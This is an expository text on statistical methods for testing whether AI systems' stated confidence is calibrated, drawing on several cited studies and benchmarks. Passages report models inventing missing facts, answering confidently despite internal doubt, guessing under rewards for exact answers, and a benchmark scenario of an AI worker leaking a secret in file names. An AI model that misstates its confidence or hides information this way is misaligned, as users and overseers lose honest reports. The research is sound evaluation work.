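Many researchers use the bootstrap to put error bars on calibration error. From 100 original cases, it draws a new sample of 100 with replacement, recalculates the error, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is meant to show the uncertainty. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated data with a known true error, using 1,000 datasets of 100 cases for each setting. When the true error was small, the 90% bootstrap intervals contained it much less than 90% of the time.

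The office's table shows why. The bootstrap draws each new sample as if the observed shares of 55%, 70% and 85% were the true rates, but those shares include noise. So even if the system were perfectly calibrated, the bootstrap would simulate a miscalibrated one. Drawing new samples also adds more noise, which is measured as calibration error.

Sun and colleagues start from a better estimate of the squared calibration error. Let $u_a$ be 1 minus the confidence if conclusion $a$ is right, and 0 minus the confidence if it is wrong. In each bin they multiply these differences for every pair of distinct files and average the products:

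$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\frac{1}{n_k-1}\sum_{a\neq b}u_a u_b.$$

The noise in two unrelated files is independent, so it averages out when their differences are multiplied together, leaving only the bin's true squared gap. The usual estimate also multiplies each file's difference by itself, and those squares are always positive, so their noise doesn't average out. For the office's table, the usual squared error is 0.0085 and the corrected one is 0.0024. Their square roots, 9.2 and 4.9 points, are easier to compare with a gap.

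As cases are added, the noise in $T$ shrinks at different rates for calibrated and miscalibrated systems. Sun and colleagues therefore use a separate formula for each, and include zero in the interval for calibration error when $T$ is small enough for a calibrated system to have produced it. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other data, the bootstrap interval was 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, but their interval was 0 to 8.3%, which is consistent with calibration.

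Sun and colleagues also asked four open language models to state their confidence on 100 business ethics exam questions. With 20 bins, the models' ordinary ECEs were 37%, 14%, 9% and 7%, but only the first model was significantly miscalibrated. The other three could still have errors that matter. Sun and colleagues suggest that a provider whose interval reaches zero can argue that its model is indistinguishable from a calibrated one on the given data. A provider could get that result by testing on very few cases, so a buyer should look at the upper end of the interval.

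Their theory assumes that confidences are spread continuously over the whole scale, but language models tend to write a few round numbers. For the office's three levels, it is safer to simulate calibrated outcomes, as is done for consistency bars. A calibrated system would produce a corrected error of 0.0024 or more in about one sample in five, so this measure provides no evidence of a fault. The average gap does provide evidence, and so does a chi-square statistic that compares the actual numbers of right and wrong conclusions with the expected numbers. Sun and colleagues trace this kind of statistic back to Pearson. It gives more weight to the 95% group, where a calibrated system would make only two errors. A calibrated system would produce a chi-square value at least as high as the office's in about 1% of samples.

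Three reasonable tests of the same table therefore give quite different results. An office that runs all three and reports the most convenient result will mislead its readers, so it should choose one test before looking at the outcomes.

Popordanoska and colleagues offer a smoothed estimator for the calibration part of any proper score, with a bias that shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$. That rate is guaranteed only for large samples, so we can infer little from it about the size of the bias at forty files.

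All these methods need files that were not used to build the system. When Sun and colleagues mixed an image classifier's training pictures into its test set, the measured calibration error fell, and on training pictures alone it was close to zero. An office with few settled files may want to use the same ones as examples in the system's instructions and to check its confidence, but this could make the system look better calibrated than it is.

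### Tests that stay valid while cases arrive

The files arrive monthly, and the office will want to look at the results each time. Suppose that at the end of every month it tests the average gap on all files so far, at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result. A perfectly calibrated system then has about a 19% chance of failing within ten months. Ordinary tests keep their stated error rate only if the evaluator fixes the evaluation period in advance.

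*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) removes this restriction with e-values. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. The paper's tests are for weather forecasts that give a probability for every possible outcome, such as each amount of rain, but the idea also works for conclusions that are right or wrong.

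Suppose the evaluator suspects that the true odds of a right conclusion are half the stated odds. A stated 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and half of that is 9.5 to 1, or 90.5%. For each file with stated confidence $c$ and suspected rate $q$, the evaluator multiplies a running total, which starts at 1, by

$$\frac{q}{c}\ \text{ if the conclusion is right},\qquad \frac{1-q}{1-c}\ \text{ if it is wrong}.$$

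When the system states 95% confidence, a right conclusion multiplies the total by 0.952 and a wrong one multiplies it by 1.905. If the system is calibrated, the average factor is 0.95 × 0.952 + 0.05 × 1.905 = 1, so the total does not grow on average. The chance that a calibrated system's total ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty, no matter how often the office checks the total or when it stops.

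On the 100 files, the total, which is an e-value, reaches 15.5. Dividing one by it gives a cautious p-value of 6.5%, compared with about 1% for the average gap on the same files. This method lets the office check the results every month, but it takes longer to reach a conclusion. If the system continued to fail at the same rates, the total would pass 20 after about 110 files.

The evaluator has to choose the suspected rate for each file before learning its outcome, but can update the guess from earlier files. A bad guess makes the test slower to find a fault but not more likely to flag a calibrated system. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) reports that Arnold and colleagues update their guesses this way in their weather tests, and it applies those tests to forecasts of several quantities at once.

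E-values also let the office keep the same running total when the supplier replaces the model, because the hypothesis being tested is that the system is calibrated, whichever version wrote the conclusion. A high total would show that at least one version was miscalibrated, but not which one.

*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* also notes that an e-value doesn't identify the kind of miscalibration. A plot of e-values over time can point to periods worth studying. The test becomes stricter when forecasts overlap, which happens when a forecaster predicts several days ahead and issues new forecasts before the earlier outcomes are known. For forecasts five days ahead, the threshold at the 5% level rises from 20 to about 87. Related files cause a similar problem for the office. If four claims depend on the same clause, multiplying their four factors counts one piece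 of evidence four times.

### Running the system many times on the same case

A single answer is a poor guide to how likely a system is to succeed on a case. Yang and colleagues tested a small open model on trivia questions and compared its single answers with its success rates over many runs. For questions it got wrong in a single run, its success rates over many runs ranged from 0 to 100%.

The formula for separate files also applies to repeated runs. Over $K$ runs of a case with true success rate $p$, the share right has variance $p(1-p)/K$. With 100 runs, the standard error is at most five points, so a 95% interval extends up to ten points in each direction. Reducing that to five points would take 385 runs in the worst case, when $p$ is 50%. Yang and colleagues chose 100 runs to balance cost and reliability. To test this choice, they took 200 runs per question as the reference, drew 1,000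 subsamples of each size, from 10 to 190 runs, and measured how much the Brier scores and the ranking of confidence methods varied. They judged 100 runs reliable for their purposes. However, the larger subsamples share most of their runs with the reference, so they would agree with it more closely than fresh runs would.

An evaluator who compares confidence with the measured success rate $\hat p$ can subtract the effect of the remaining noise from the squared error. The noise adds $p(1-p)/K$ on average, and $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(K-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of that amount. Yang and colleagues point out that the correction doesn't change the ranking of confidence methods, because it subtracts the same amount from each method's error.

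With 100 runs the noise is at most 0.0025, small enough for large faults to show. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, another small open model, for its chance of answering hard factual questions correctly before it answered them. The squared error of its stated confidences was 0.47, and random numbers between 0 and 1 would have had a lower error, 0.31.

A few runs per case make a system look more variable from case to case than it is. Dai and colleagues give an example with repeated outcomes that also applies to repeated answers. If every case has a true success rate of 50% and an evaluator looks at two results for each, a quarter of the cases will show 0%, half will show 50% and a quarter will show 100%. Someone who took those figures as the true rates would think some cases were easy for the system and others impossible.

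More runs do not add more cases. For $N$ cases with $K$ runs each, the variance of the average gap is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{K}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between cases of the difference between stated confidence and true success rate, and the bar denotes an average over cases. More runs reduce only the second term. The system that always states 70% and has success rates of 90% and 50% has $\sigma^2=0.04$ and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.17. Ten runs on each of forty files, 400 answers in all, are then worth as much as single answers on about 147 files. Even unlimited runs on those forty files could not be worth more than 210.

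That is still worthwhile for the office, since one ruling by a reviewer settles whether each of the ten conclusions was right. But the gain depends on how much the system's conclusions vary between runs. If it reaches the same conclusion every time, the later runs add nothing. Repeated runs also can't show how the system would do on kinds of files that are missing from the forty.

### Constructed cases with exact probabilities

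An evaluator can remove the luck in the outcomes altogether by using invented cases with known probabilities, such as the memos that Dai and colleagues wrote for ProbabilityBench. Each of their three "worlds" has a set of underlying facts with fixed probabilities, and a rule that determines the outcome from those facts. A template turns some of the facts into a memo and leaves out the rest. Different sets of facts can produce the same memo but different outcomes, so the right answer to the question in the memo is a probability:

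$$p^*=\frac{\text{total probability of the facts that fit the memo and give the outcome}}{\text{total probability of the facts that fit the memo}}.$$

The simplest example is the world about information leaks. An AI worker has a secret, one letter of the alphabet, and it files reports under names that contain 16 random letters. With a probability of one half, it leaks the secret by writing it at a fixed position in the name. The memo shows the file name and a range of $m$ letters that includes the secret. If the worker leaked the letter, the letter at that position must be in the range. If it didn't, the letter there is in the range by chance with probability $m/26$. When the letter is in the range, the probability of a leak is therefore

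$$\frac{1}{1+m/26}=\frac{26}{26+m}.$$

The probability is 96% if the memo states the exact secret, 87% if it gives four possible letters, 76% if it gives eight, and zero if the letter lies outside the range. The evaluator therefore knows exactly how far confidence should fall as they withhold evidence, which is not possible with a real file.

In the other two worlds, a score combines eight factors, such as a paper's novelty or a company's cash buffer, with a random adjustment that is left out of every memo. A paper is accepted if its score is high enough and it has no serious flaw, and a company defaults if its resources fall short of its obligations. Every memo also contains eight irrelevant details, such as the number of figures in a paper, and the models aren't told which details matter. Each world has three settings, which hide progressively more information.

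| World | Hidden at the medium setting | Hidden as well at the high setting | Lowest possible error rate (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper reviews | Novelty | Technical validity | 3.4%, 9.1%, 10.9% |
| Information leaks | The exact letter | The four-letter range | 1.9%, 7.4%, 14.5% |
| Company defaults | Cash buffer | Principal due soon | 2.6%, 10.8%, 16.7% |

To score a stated probability $q$, Dai and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probability:

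$$\mathrm{KL}=p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{q}+(1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-q}.$$

The avoidable part of the expected log score is zero only if $q$ equals $p^*$. If the true probability of acceptance is 86%, it is 0.012 for a stated confidence of 80% and 0.059 for 95%. The evaluator can calculate it without an outcome, so one memo is enough to show that 95% was too high for that memo. Showing this with ordinary outcomes would take about 52 such memos. Several hundred memos are still useful because a model's errors differ from memo to memo.

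Dai and colleagues tested 16 models at the medium setting on 300 memos per world for each of three random seeds. They first gave each model 25 example memos with their outcomes. The seed determined which example and test memos were drawn. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in the paper-review world, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two. Specialised "decision models", which return a probability instead of written text, mostly offered the best results for their price.

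More examples sometimes made a model's probabilities worse. In the paper-review world, GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence rose from 0.199 with no examples to 0.411 with fifty. The published figures imply that a forecaster who ignored the memos and always stated the overall acceptance rate, 24%, would have a divergence of about 0.36. Luna did worse than this with fifty examples, even though it could have estimated that rate from the examples.

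Researchers can also use the worlds to test the measures themselves. Multicalibration requires a system to be calibrated within every subgroup of cases, for instance on both complete and incomplete files. Dai and colleagues measured it with ten bins and about fifty overlapping groups per world, and took the largest error across all combinations of bin and group. When they gave the estimator the true probabilities, which have zero multicalibration error, the estimated error was still positive at every sample size they tried. Sampling noise causes this, as it does for the ECE of a calibrated system, and taking the largest of some five hundred noisy values makes it worse. The estimates moved towards the correct values as the samples grew. An office that splits its files into many groups and reports the worst one will therefore find some error even if the system is perfectly calibrated.

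### Whether results on constructed cases carry over

Constructed cases show whether a model can turn a written description and some past examples into an accurate probability. If a model does this badly with clear, short memos, there is little reason to expect it to do better with a file of scanned letters and a long contract. Doing well with the memos is weaker evidence that it would do well with such a file, because every memo uses a fixed phrase for each fact, so the model never has to decide what an ambiguous sentence means or whether an expert is mistaken. Dai and colleagues describe richer, free-form text as a harder direction for future work, because the wording could reveal or lose information and the probabilities would no longer be exact.

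On real files, a system can also draw on its training. Its training data may have covered how courts treat a certain clause, but could not have covered the invented rule for accepting papers. The system could therefore be better calibrated on real files than on constructed ones, or worse if that data is out of date.

In their results, the best model in one constructed world was not the best in the other two, and extra examples improved Luna's probabilities for company defaults but worsened those for paper reviews. An office therefore can't assume that results from constructed cases carry over to its own files. It can use constructed cases to decide what to look for in the forty settled ones, but not to replace them. For example, if a system states 95% on constructed files where the true rate is 75%, the office can use the average gap to test for the same overconfidence on real files.

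The office can also use constructed cases to check its evaluation method, as Dai and colleagues hope others will do. For example, the office can simulate forty files from a calibrated system, apply the method, and count how often it reports a fault.

### Thresholds for accepting a conclusion without review

Some offices only need to know which conclusions they can accept without a human check. Split conformal prediction uses a small number of settled cases to give a guarantee for such decisions, even if the stated confidences are badly calibrated. Vangala and Navya (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, applied it to text classifiers that sort news articles and tweets in African languages and pass doubtful cases to a person.

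The office could use it as follows. For each of $n$ settled files, it writes down a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct answer. A right conclusion marked 95% scores 0.05 and a wrong one scores 0.95. The office picks a target $\alpha$, such as 10%, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

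where the brackets mean rounding up. For each new file, the office lists every answer to which the system gives a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If the list contains exactly one answer, the office accepts it, and otherwise a reviewer decides.

The method guarantees that at most a share $\alpha$ of all files will get a wrong conclusion without review. This guarantee requires the settled and new files to be exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mix and their order carries no information. The method needs at least nine settled files for a target of 10%, and 99 for 1%.

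On the office's 100 files, $k$ is 91 and the threshold score is 0.8, so the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 20%. A conclusion marked 95% leaves only 5% for the opposite answer, which stays off the list, and the office accepts the conclusion. A conclusion marked 80% leaves exactly 20%, so both answers are on the list and the file goes to a reviewer. The office accepts 40 files without review, all marked 95%, and six of those conclusions are wrong. Those six errors are 6% of all files, which meets the 10% target, but they are 15% of the accepted files, so the system is still overconfident when it marks a conclusion 95%.

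Unlike calibration, the conformal guarantee does not cover stated confidence, and its 10% figure counts files sent to a reviewer as successes. A reader who sees "95%" beside an accepted conclusion therefore cannot infer anything about its chance of being right from the office's use of a conformal threshold.

The guarantee of at least 90% coverage is also an average over many possible sets of settled files. Coverage is the share of files whose correct answer is on the list. Vangala and Navya set thresholds separately for each language with 20 to 200 labelled examples. Coverage averaged close to 90% even with 20 examples, but its standard deviation across random draws was six points with 20, about three with 100 and two with 200. They recommend using 100 to 200. With the office's forty files, the standard deviation would be 4.6 points, and there would be a 13% chance that the true coverage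 is below 85%.

A single threshold for all cases can hide poor results for one group. On news articles in 16 languages, a pooled threshold had an average coverage of 90.2%, but only 77.5% for Somali. When the pooled system labelled a Somali article without review, the label was right 79.5% of the time. Separate thresholds brought coverage for every language to between 89% and 91%, but the system then had to send 43% of the Somali articles to a person instead of 9.5%. The office's incomplete files could have the same problem. They would then need their own threshold, and setting it would take a hundred or more settled cases with incomplete files.

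Exchangeability can fail without anyone noticing. Vangala and Navya set thresholds on the official development set of a tweet collection and tested them on its official test set. Coverage for Moroccan Arabic was 80%, compared with 90% when they mixed the two sets at random. A new model version or a change in the kind of disputes would break the office's guarantee in the same way.

The table compares the methods for the office's system. For the methods that are tests, the number of files is based on the error rates used above.

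| Method | Cases needed | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | About 25 for a gap of 20 points, 40 for 15 points, 110 for 9 points | The system is overconfident or underconfident on average |
| Two-number recalibration with shrinkage | Usable from about 40, but the evaluator's assumptions dominate at first | A provisional correction for each stated confidence |
| Wilson or exact interval at one level | 59 without an error to show that at least 95% are right | A range for the true success rate at that level |
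| Interval for squared calibration error | At 100, it often includes zero | An upper limit on miscalibration, and sometimes proof that it exists |
| E-values | No fixed number; about 110 in the example | Evidence against calibration, valid at any time |
| Repeated answers | The same cases, with about 100 runs each | The system's success rate on those cases |
| Constructed cases | No real ones; 300 per world and seed in ProbabilityBench | The exact error of each stated probability on invented cases |
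| Conformal threshold | At least 9 for a 10% target; 100 to 200 for a stable result | A limit on wrong conclusions accepted without review, as a share of all similar files |

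## Experiments that change the evidence and watch the confidence

In a paired design, an evaluator runs the system on a complete case file, removes a document such as the expert's report, and runs the system again. The question and the correct answer stay the same, so each case serves as its own control.

Pairing also reduces noise. Suppose stated confidence has a standard deviation of 15 points across files, but the change after removing the report has a standard deviation of 12 points. With twenty files, the average change has a standard error of 2.7 points. Comparing twenty complete files with twenty different incomplete ones would give a standard error of 4.7 points, so each group would need about three times as many files to be equally precise.

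To see whether confidence changes, the office doesn't need to know which conclusions were right, so it can include the many files its reviewers haven't settled and may never settle.

### A sign test on twenty files

Suppose a clerk picks 20 files and marks the document in each that decides the case in the claimant's favour. The evaluator removes that document, and the system's confidence in its conclusion falls in 15 files and rises in five. If removal made no difference, falls and rises would be equally likely, like heads and tails. The chance of at least 15 falls would be

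$$P(X\ge 15)=\frac{\binom{20}{15}+\binom{20}{16}+\dots+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.02.$$

This is a sign test, and it is one-sided because the office predicted a fall in confidence before it looked at the results. For some documents, the office would have to predict a rise. For example, removing a letter that alleges forgery should raise confidence in "valid".

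The test shows the direction of the change but not whether its size is correct. In all 15 files where confidence fell, it might have gone only from 85% to 84% while the chance of a right conclusion dropped from 90% to 50%. A system with perfect evidence sensitivity, meaning that its confidence changes by as much as its chance of success, would get the same p-value if its confidence fell in the same 15 files.

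Language models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, so it may stay the same when the evidence changes. The sign test ignores these ties. If confidence fell in seven files, rose in one and stayed the same in 12, the p-value would be 0.035, even though confidence didn't change in most files. An evaluator should therefore report the number of ties next to the p-value.

Twenty files is also a small sample. If removal lowers confidence in three out of four files in the long run, a test at the 5% level detects this about 62% of the time with 20 files and about 95% of the time with 40.

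To check whether confidence changed by the right amount, the office needs settled cases and repeated runs. Suppose it runs the system ten times on each version of 20 settled cases, and success averages 90% with the document and 50% without it. The 40-point difference has a standard error of about four points from variation between runs, and somewhat more once differences between cases are included. That is precise enough to show that a drop in confidence of only eight points was too small.

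### Graded evidence in diagnoses and three-step questions

Li and colleagues used this kind of design with many versions of each problem. The problems were 60 real emergency admissions (each with one of four abdominal diseases), 63 cases based on medical exam questions, and 80 questions that take three steps to answer from Wikipedia paragraphs. Their versions made 1,262 evidence states in total, and four language models each answered ten times from every state.

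In the medical cases, every state included the patient's history, and most added some combination of physical examination, imaging and other tests. In the Wikipedia questions, the models saw none, one, two or all three of the paragraphs they needed. Li and colleagues replaced the missing paragraphs with related but unhelpful ones, so that every state except the bare question had three paragraphs. They also shuffled the paragraphs once for each question and kept that order. This kept the models from inferring how much evidence they had from the number or position of the paragraphs.

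Li and colleagues compared three measures of a model's confidence, all taken before it answered. The first was its stated confidence, a written estimate of its chance of answering correctly. The other two were computed from token probabilities and gave the probability that the model would choose to answer instead of seeking more information, one before and one after it was trained on its measured success rates.

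To test whether confidence followed the evidence, they took every pair of states $s$ and $t$ of the same problem $i$, with $t$ the fuller one, and calculated the change correlation:

$$\rho_\Delta=\mathrm{Corr}\bigl(c_{i,t}-c_{i,s},\ \hat p_{i,t}-\hat p_{i,s}\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is the confidence and $\hat p$ is the share of the ten answers that are correct. If confidence rises by the same amount whenever evidence arrives, that rise doesn't count toward the correlation, which depends only on how each change differs from the average change. The table shows the results for three of the models.

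| Model | Confidence | Emergency admissions | Exam cases | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Stated | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| | Untrained token probability | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| | Trained token probability | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stated | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| | Untrained token probability | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| | Trained token probability | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
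| Qwen3.5-4B | Stated | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| | Untrained token probability | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| | Trained token probability | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

All the correlations are positive, so stated confidence contains some information about the evidence, but only a little. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight line can explain, and for stated confidence this is between 1% and 17%. In eight of the nine comparisons, the untrained token probability followed the evidence better than stated confidence did.

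The low figures for emergency admissions should be read with some caution. Kimi K2.6 was usually right even with little evidence, and for about three quarters of the pairs its measured success changed by at most one answer in ten. Much of that change is random variation between repeated answers, which no stated confidence could predict. The sample is also small, with 60 patients. If each patient counted as a single observation, a correlation of 0.25 would have a standard error of about 0.12. The true precision is better because each patient supplies 15 pairs, but the gain is limited because those pairs are related.

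A correlation also ignores scale, so a system whose confidence always moved by a tenth of the correct amount would score a perfect 1. Li and colleagues therefore also report the average distance between the change in confidence and the change in success. For stated confidence, this distance ranged from 18 to 40 points across the four models and three datasets. Training reduced the range to 18–29 points, which is still large. However, confidence that hardly moves does well on this measure wherever success hardly moves, which is why Kimi K2.6's stated confidence did slightly better than the trained figure for the emergency admissions.

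One of the three-step questions asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. The first relevant paragraph shows that the religion is Islam, the second shows that the first convert was Ali, and only the third names the arbitrator, Abu Musa Ashaari. On questions like this, with only the first two paragraphs present, the token probability before training averaged 71%, while the models' success rate was 6%. The probability had risen with each of these paragraphs, although neither made the question answerable. After training, the probability was 16%. These are token probabilities, so they don't show what the model would have written if asked for a percentage.

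Untrained confidence can also move in the right direction by far too little. In the case of a two-day-old boy with a bowel obstruction, Qwen3.5-9B named the correct disease in two of ten answers from the history alone, and in all ten when it also had an X-ray and a biopsy. Its untrained confidence rose only from 96% to 100%, which a sign test would count as a success. On the question about Alaska and the Senate, the same model's untrained confidence moved in the wrong direction, falling from 50% to 11% when it was given the decisive paragraph, while its accuracy rose from zero to 20%.

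When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on varied evidence, its change correlation on the three-step questions was 0.67, compared with 0.53 after as many training steps on complete evidence alone. The benefit carried over only partly to new kinds of cases. An estimator trained on the exam cases followed the evidence in the emergency admissions better than the untrained one (0.32 against 0.25), but its Brier score was worse (0.167 against 0.124). It had learned from cases in which the model was right half the time, and its stated confidences were too low for patients on whom the model was right 81% of the time. An office that bought such an estimator would still have to calibrate it on its own files.

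### Real hints and placebo hints

A system's confidence might rise during a conversation only because the conversation gets longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's confidence before a hint, after a real hint, and after a placebo, which was an exchange of similar form that contained no information. In one placebo, the question was whether this was a valid hint, and the answer was yes.

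The experiments used two guessing games, one about cities and one based on twenty questions, with four models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families and five ways of measuring confidence. Confidence changed by a statistically significant amount in 27 of the 40 comparisons after the real hint and in 18 after the placebo. If the placebo had no effect, about two would be significant by chance. The table shows some of the average confidences in the city game.

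| Model | Confidence | Before | After placebo | After real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stated | 71% | 74% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sufficiency probe | 14% | 3% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True-or-false question | 74% | 85% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stated | 69% | 68% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | True-or-false question | 52% | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Sufficiency probe | 65% | 53% | 52% |

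The true-or-false question measures confidence as the probability that the model calls its own answer true. By this measure, Qwen2.5 72B's confidence rose by 29 points after the real hint and by half as much after the placebo. Llama 3.1 8B's confidence rose slightly more after the placebo than after the hint. Without the placebo, both models would have seemed to respond well to evidence.

The sufficiency probe, which tests whether the clues leave only one possible answer, worked best on Llama 3.1 70B, where confidence doubled after the real hint and fell by 11 points after the placebo. Zhang and colleagues take that fall as confirming that the probe tracks evidence, because it penalises a turn that adds no information. But the placebo removed no clues, so the answer was as well supported as before, and by their own prediction confidence should barely have changed. The fall is safer than an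 equal rise because it leads to more caution, but it still doesn't match the evidence.

On Qwen2.5 72B, the probe failed in the city game. Its confidence fell by 13 points after the real hint and by 12 after the placebo, so it reacted to the additional turn but hardly to what the turn contained. Over whole conversations, however, the same probe had the highest Kendall's τ of any method on that model and game, 0.84. This measure takes every pair of turns in a conversation and subtracts the share in which confidence fell from the share in which it rose. Both results can be true because an average can fall while most changes are rises, if the falls are larger. Kendall's τ also can't separate the effect of the clues from the effect of a growing conversation, which the placebo was meant to do.

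Stated confidence moved in the right direction for some models but not others, and it was far too high throughout. In the city game, the models were right in 13% to 19% of turns, while their average stated confidence before the tested hint was between 69% and 88%. To judge whether a hint raised confidence by the right amount, an evaluator would also need to know how much accuracy changed at that step.

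### Fewer frames of the same video

In the video experiment, Ortiz gave 300 multiple-choice questions about short clips to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. When he cut the number of frames from as many as 18 to six, the model's mean stated confidence on the matched questions fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, and the median stayed at 0.9. He concluded that confidence doesn't track how much information is available.

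The number of frames is the wrong basis for that conclusion. The model's error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so most questions were still answerable from six frames. If confidence had fallen in proportion to the number of frames, it would have dropped to about 28% while the model was right 73% of the time, making the model underconfident by 45 points.

Ortiz also ran the questions with six frames from only the first half or only the second half of each clip. In the next table, confidence and accuracy cover all the questions the model answered, so the confidences differ slightly from those above.

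| Frames shown | Mean stated confidence | Share right | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 81.8% | 76.4% | 5.4 points |
| Six, spread over the clip | 78.6% | 72.6% | 6.0 points |
| Six from the first half | 79.2% | 74.3% | 4.9 points |
| Six from the second half | 80.0% | 74.7% | 5.3 points |

The model was overconfident by about five or six points whatever it saw. With fewer frames, its confidence fell by roughly as much as its accuracy. The error rate among answers marked 90% or higher also barely changed, at 9.0% with all the frames and 8.8% with six, while the share of answers marked that high fell from 64% to 55%. On these averages, the small fall in confidence may have been close to the right size.

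The data don't prove that it was. If one answer in six switched between right and wrong, the 3.8-point loss of accuracy has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The true loss could then be anywhere from almost nothing to eight points.

The results by question type suggest that the average also hides mistakes in opposite directions. Confidence fell most on questions about causes, where the share of answers above a confidence threshold of 0.71 went from 57% to 40%, although accuracy over all answers dropped by less than three points. Accuracy fell most on descriptive questions, such as who or what is in the scene, where it dropped by six points while the share above the threshold stayed at 81%. With only 100 questions of each type, this is weak evidence, but it supports Ortiz's doubts better than the number of frames does.

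The token probabilities support Ortiz more clearly. In a separate run, the model answered with only a letter, and he used the probability of its most likely option as its confidence. With frames from the first half alone, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but confidence fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%. With the second half alone, accuracy fell by almost four points and confidence didn't fall at all.

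Ortiz acknowledges that having fewer frames does not necessarily mean having less relevant information, because videos are repetitive. As a placebo-like control, he also applied heavy image compression, which changed every frame but raised the error rate by only 0.6 points.

### Questions that lack the information they need

Other researchers remove so much information that the only good response is to abstain, or decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Others lack necessary information. For three of the datasets, the researchers created such questions themselves by taking maths and science questions with an introduction, keeping the originals, and adding copies with everything before the final question deleted. A word problem might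 be reduced to "How many apples are left?"

AbstentionBench tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should. Expressing uncertainty or pointing out the missing information counted as abstaining. Scores ranged from near-perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on MediQ, a set of medical cases with missing details. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from. These two often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

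*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, a model may have the information it needs to state its confidence accurately even when the reader sees no sign of it.

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, so its scores are weak evidence about current systems. A small language model scored the responses and agreed with human judgments on 88% of a sample, which is too low to trust small differences between models. The more lasting limit for the office is that abstention is a yes-or-no response. A system can learn to write "I don't know" when nearly everything is missing and still state 85% confidence when it lacks one important document. The benchmark also makes extreme deletions, such as removing the numbers from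 a maths problem, which can be easier to spot than an expert's report missing from a case file.

### Systems that search for their own evidence

A system with a search tool partly controls how much evidence it has, because it decides when to stop looking. *EchoSpec* (2026) tests such agents on questions for which the evidence has been deleted. Before training, a small Qwen model abstained on 47% of them. After 100 steps of training with Search-R1, which teaches a model to search by rewarding exactly correct answers, it abstained on only 3% to 14%. This reward gives no credit for admitting that the search failed, so guessing can only raise the score. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training with automatically checked rewards also reduced abstention in another family of models.

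*EchoSpec* also separates failures to find evidence from failures to use it. Its test worlds contain false claims copied across several pages, and the copies are not separate pieces of evidence. With eight repetitions, agents that didn't retrieve the primary source adopted the false claim 70% to 85% of the time. Agents that did retrieve it adopted the claim 25% to 34% of the time, no more often than with a single repetition. Repetition misled agents by filling the search results, so that they stopped searching early. The share of searches that reached the primary source fell from 53% to 72% with one repetition to between 20% and 31% with eight.

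Access to search can make confidence less reliable. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) reports that agents with search tools tend to be severely overconfident and attributes this to noise in what they retrieve. In *The Civilization Framework* (2026), agents with restricted tools for checking their answers stated an average confidence of 45.5% and were right 32.5% of the time. When they saw an incorrect suggested answer first, their confidence rose to 69.2%, but their accuracy rose only to 34.0%. These confidence results are exploratory and not corrected for the number of comparisons.

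*A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) reports that its system passed such a test, correctly declining all 12 questions for which its library held no evidence. The system was instructed to return a fixed marker in that situation, which is easier than stating a graded confidence. The result is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%, by the Wilson interval.

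### What else changes when a document goes

Removing a document also shortens the file and moves the remaining documents, and confidence may respond to those changes instead of the lost evidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) asked a model how confident it was in identical pieces of reasoning, either with the problem alone or with other context around it. On average, the model was less confident when the problem stood alone. If the office's system behaved the same way, its confidence could fall after any document was removed, relevant or not.

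Padding keeps the length constant, as in the three-paragraph states of Li and colleagues. But *NOVA* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Yoran and colleagues, who found that irrelevant passages can lower a model's accuracy. An evaluator who pads a file should therefore measure the success rate again.

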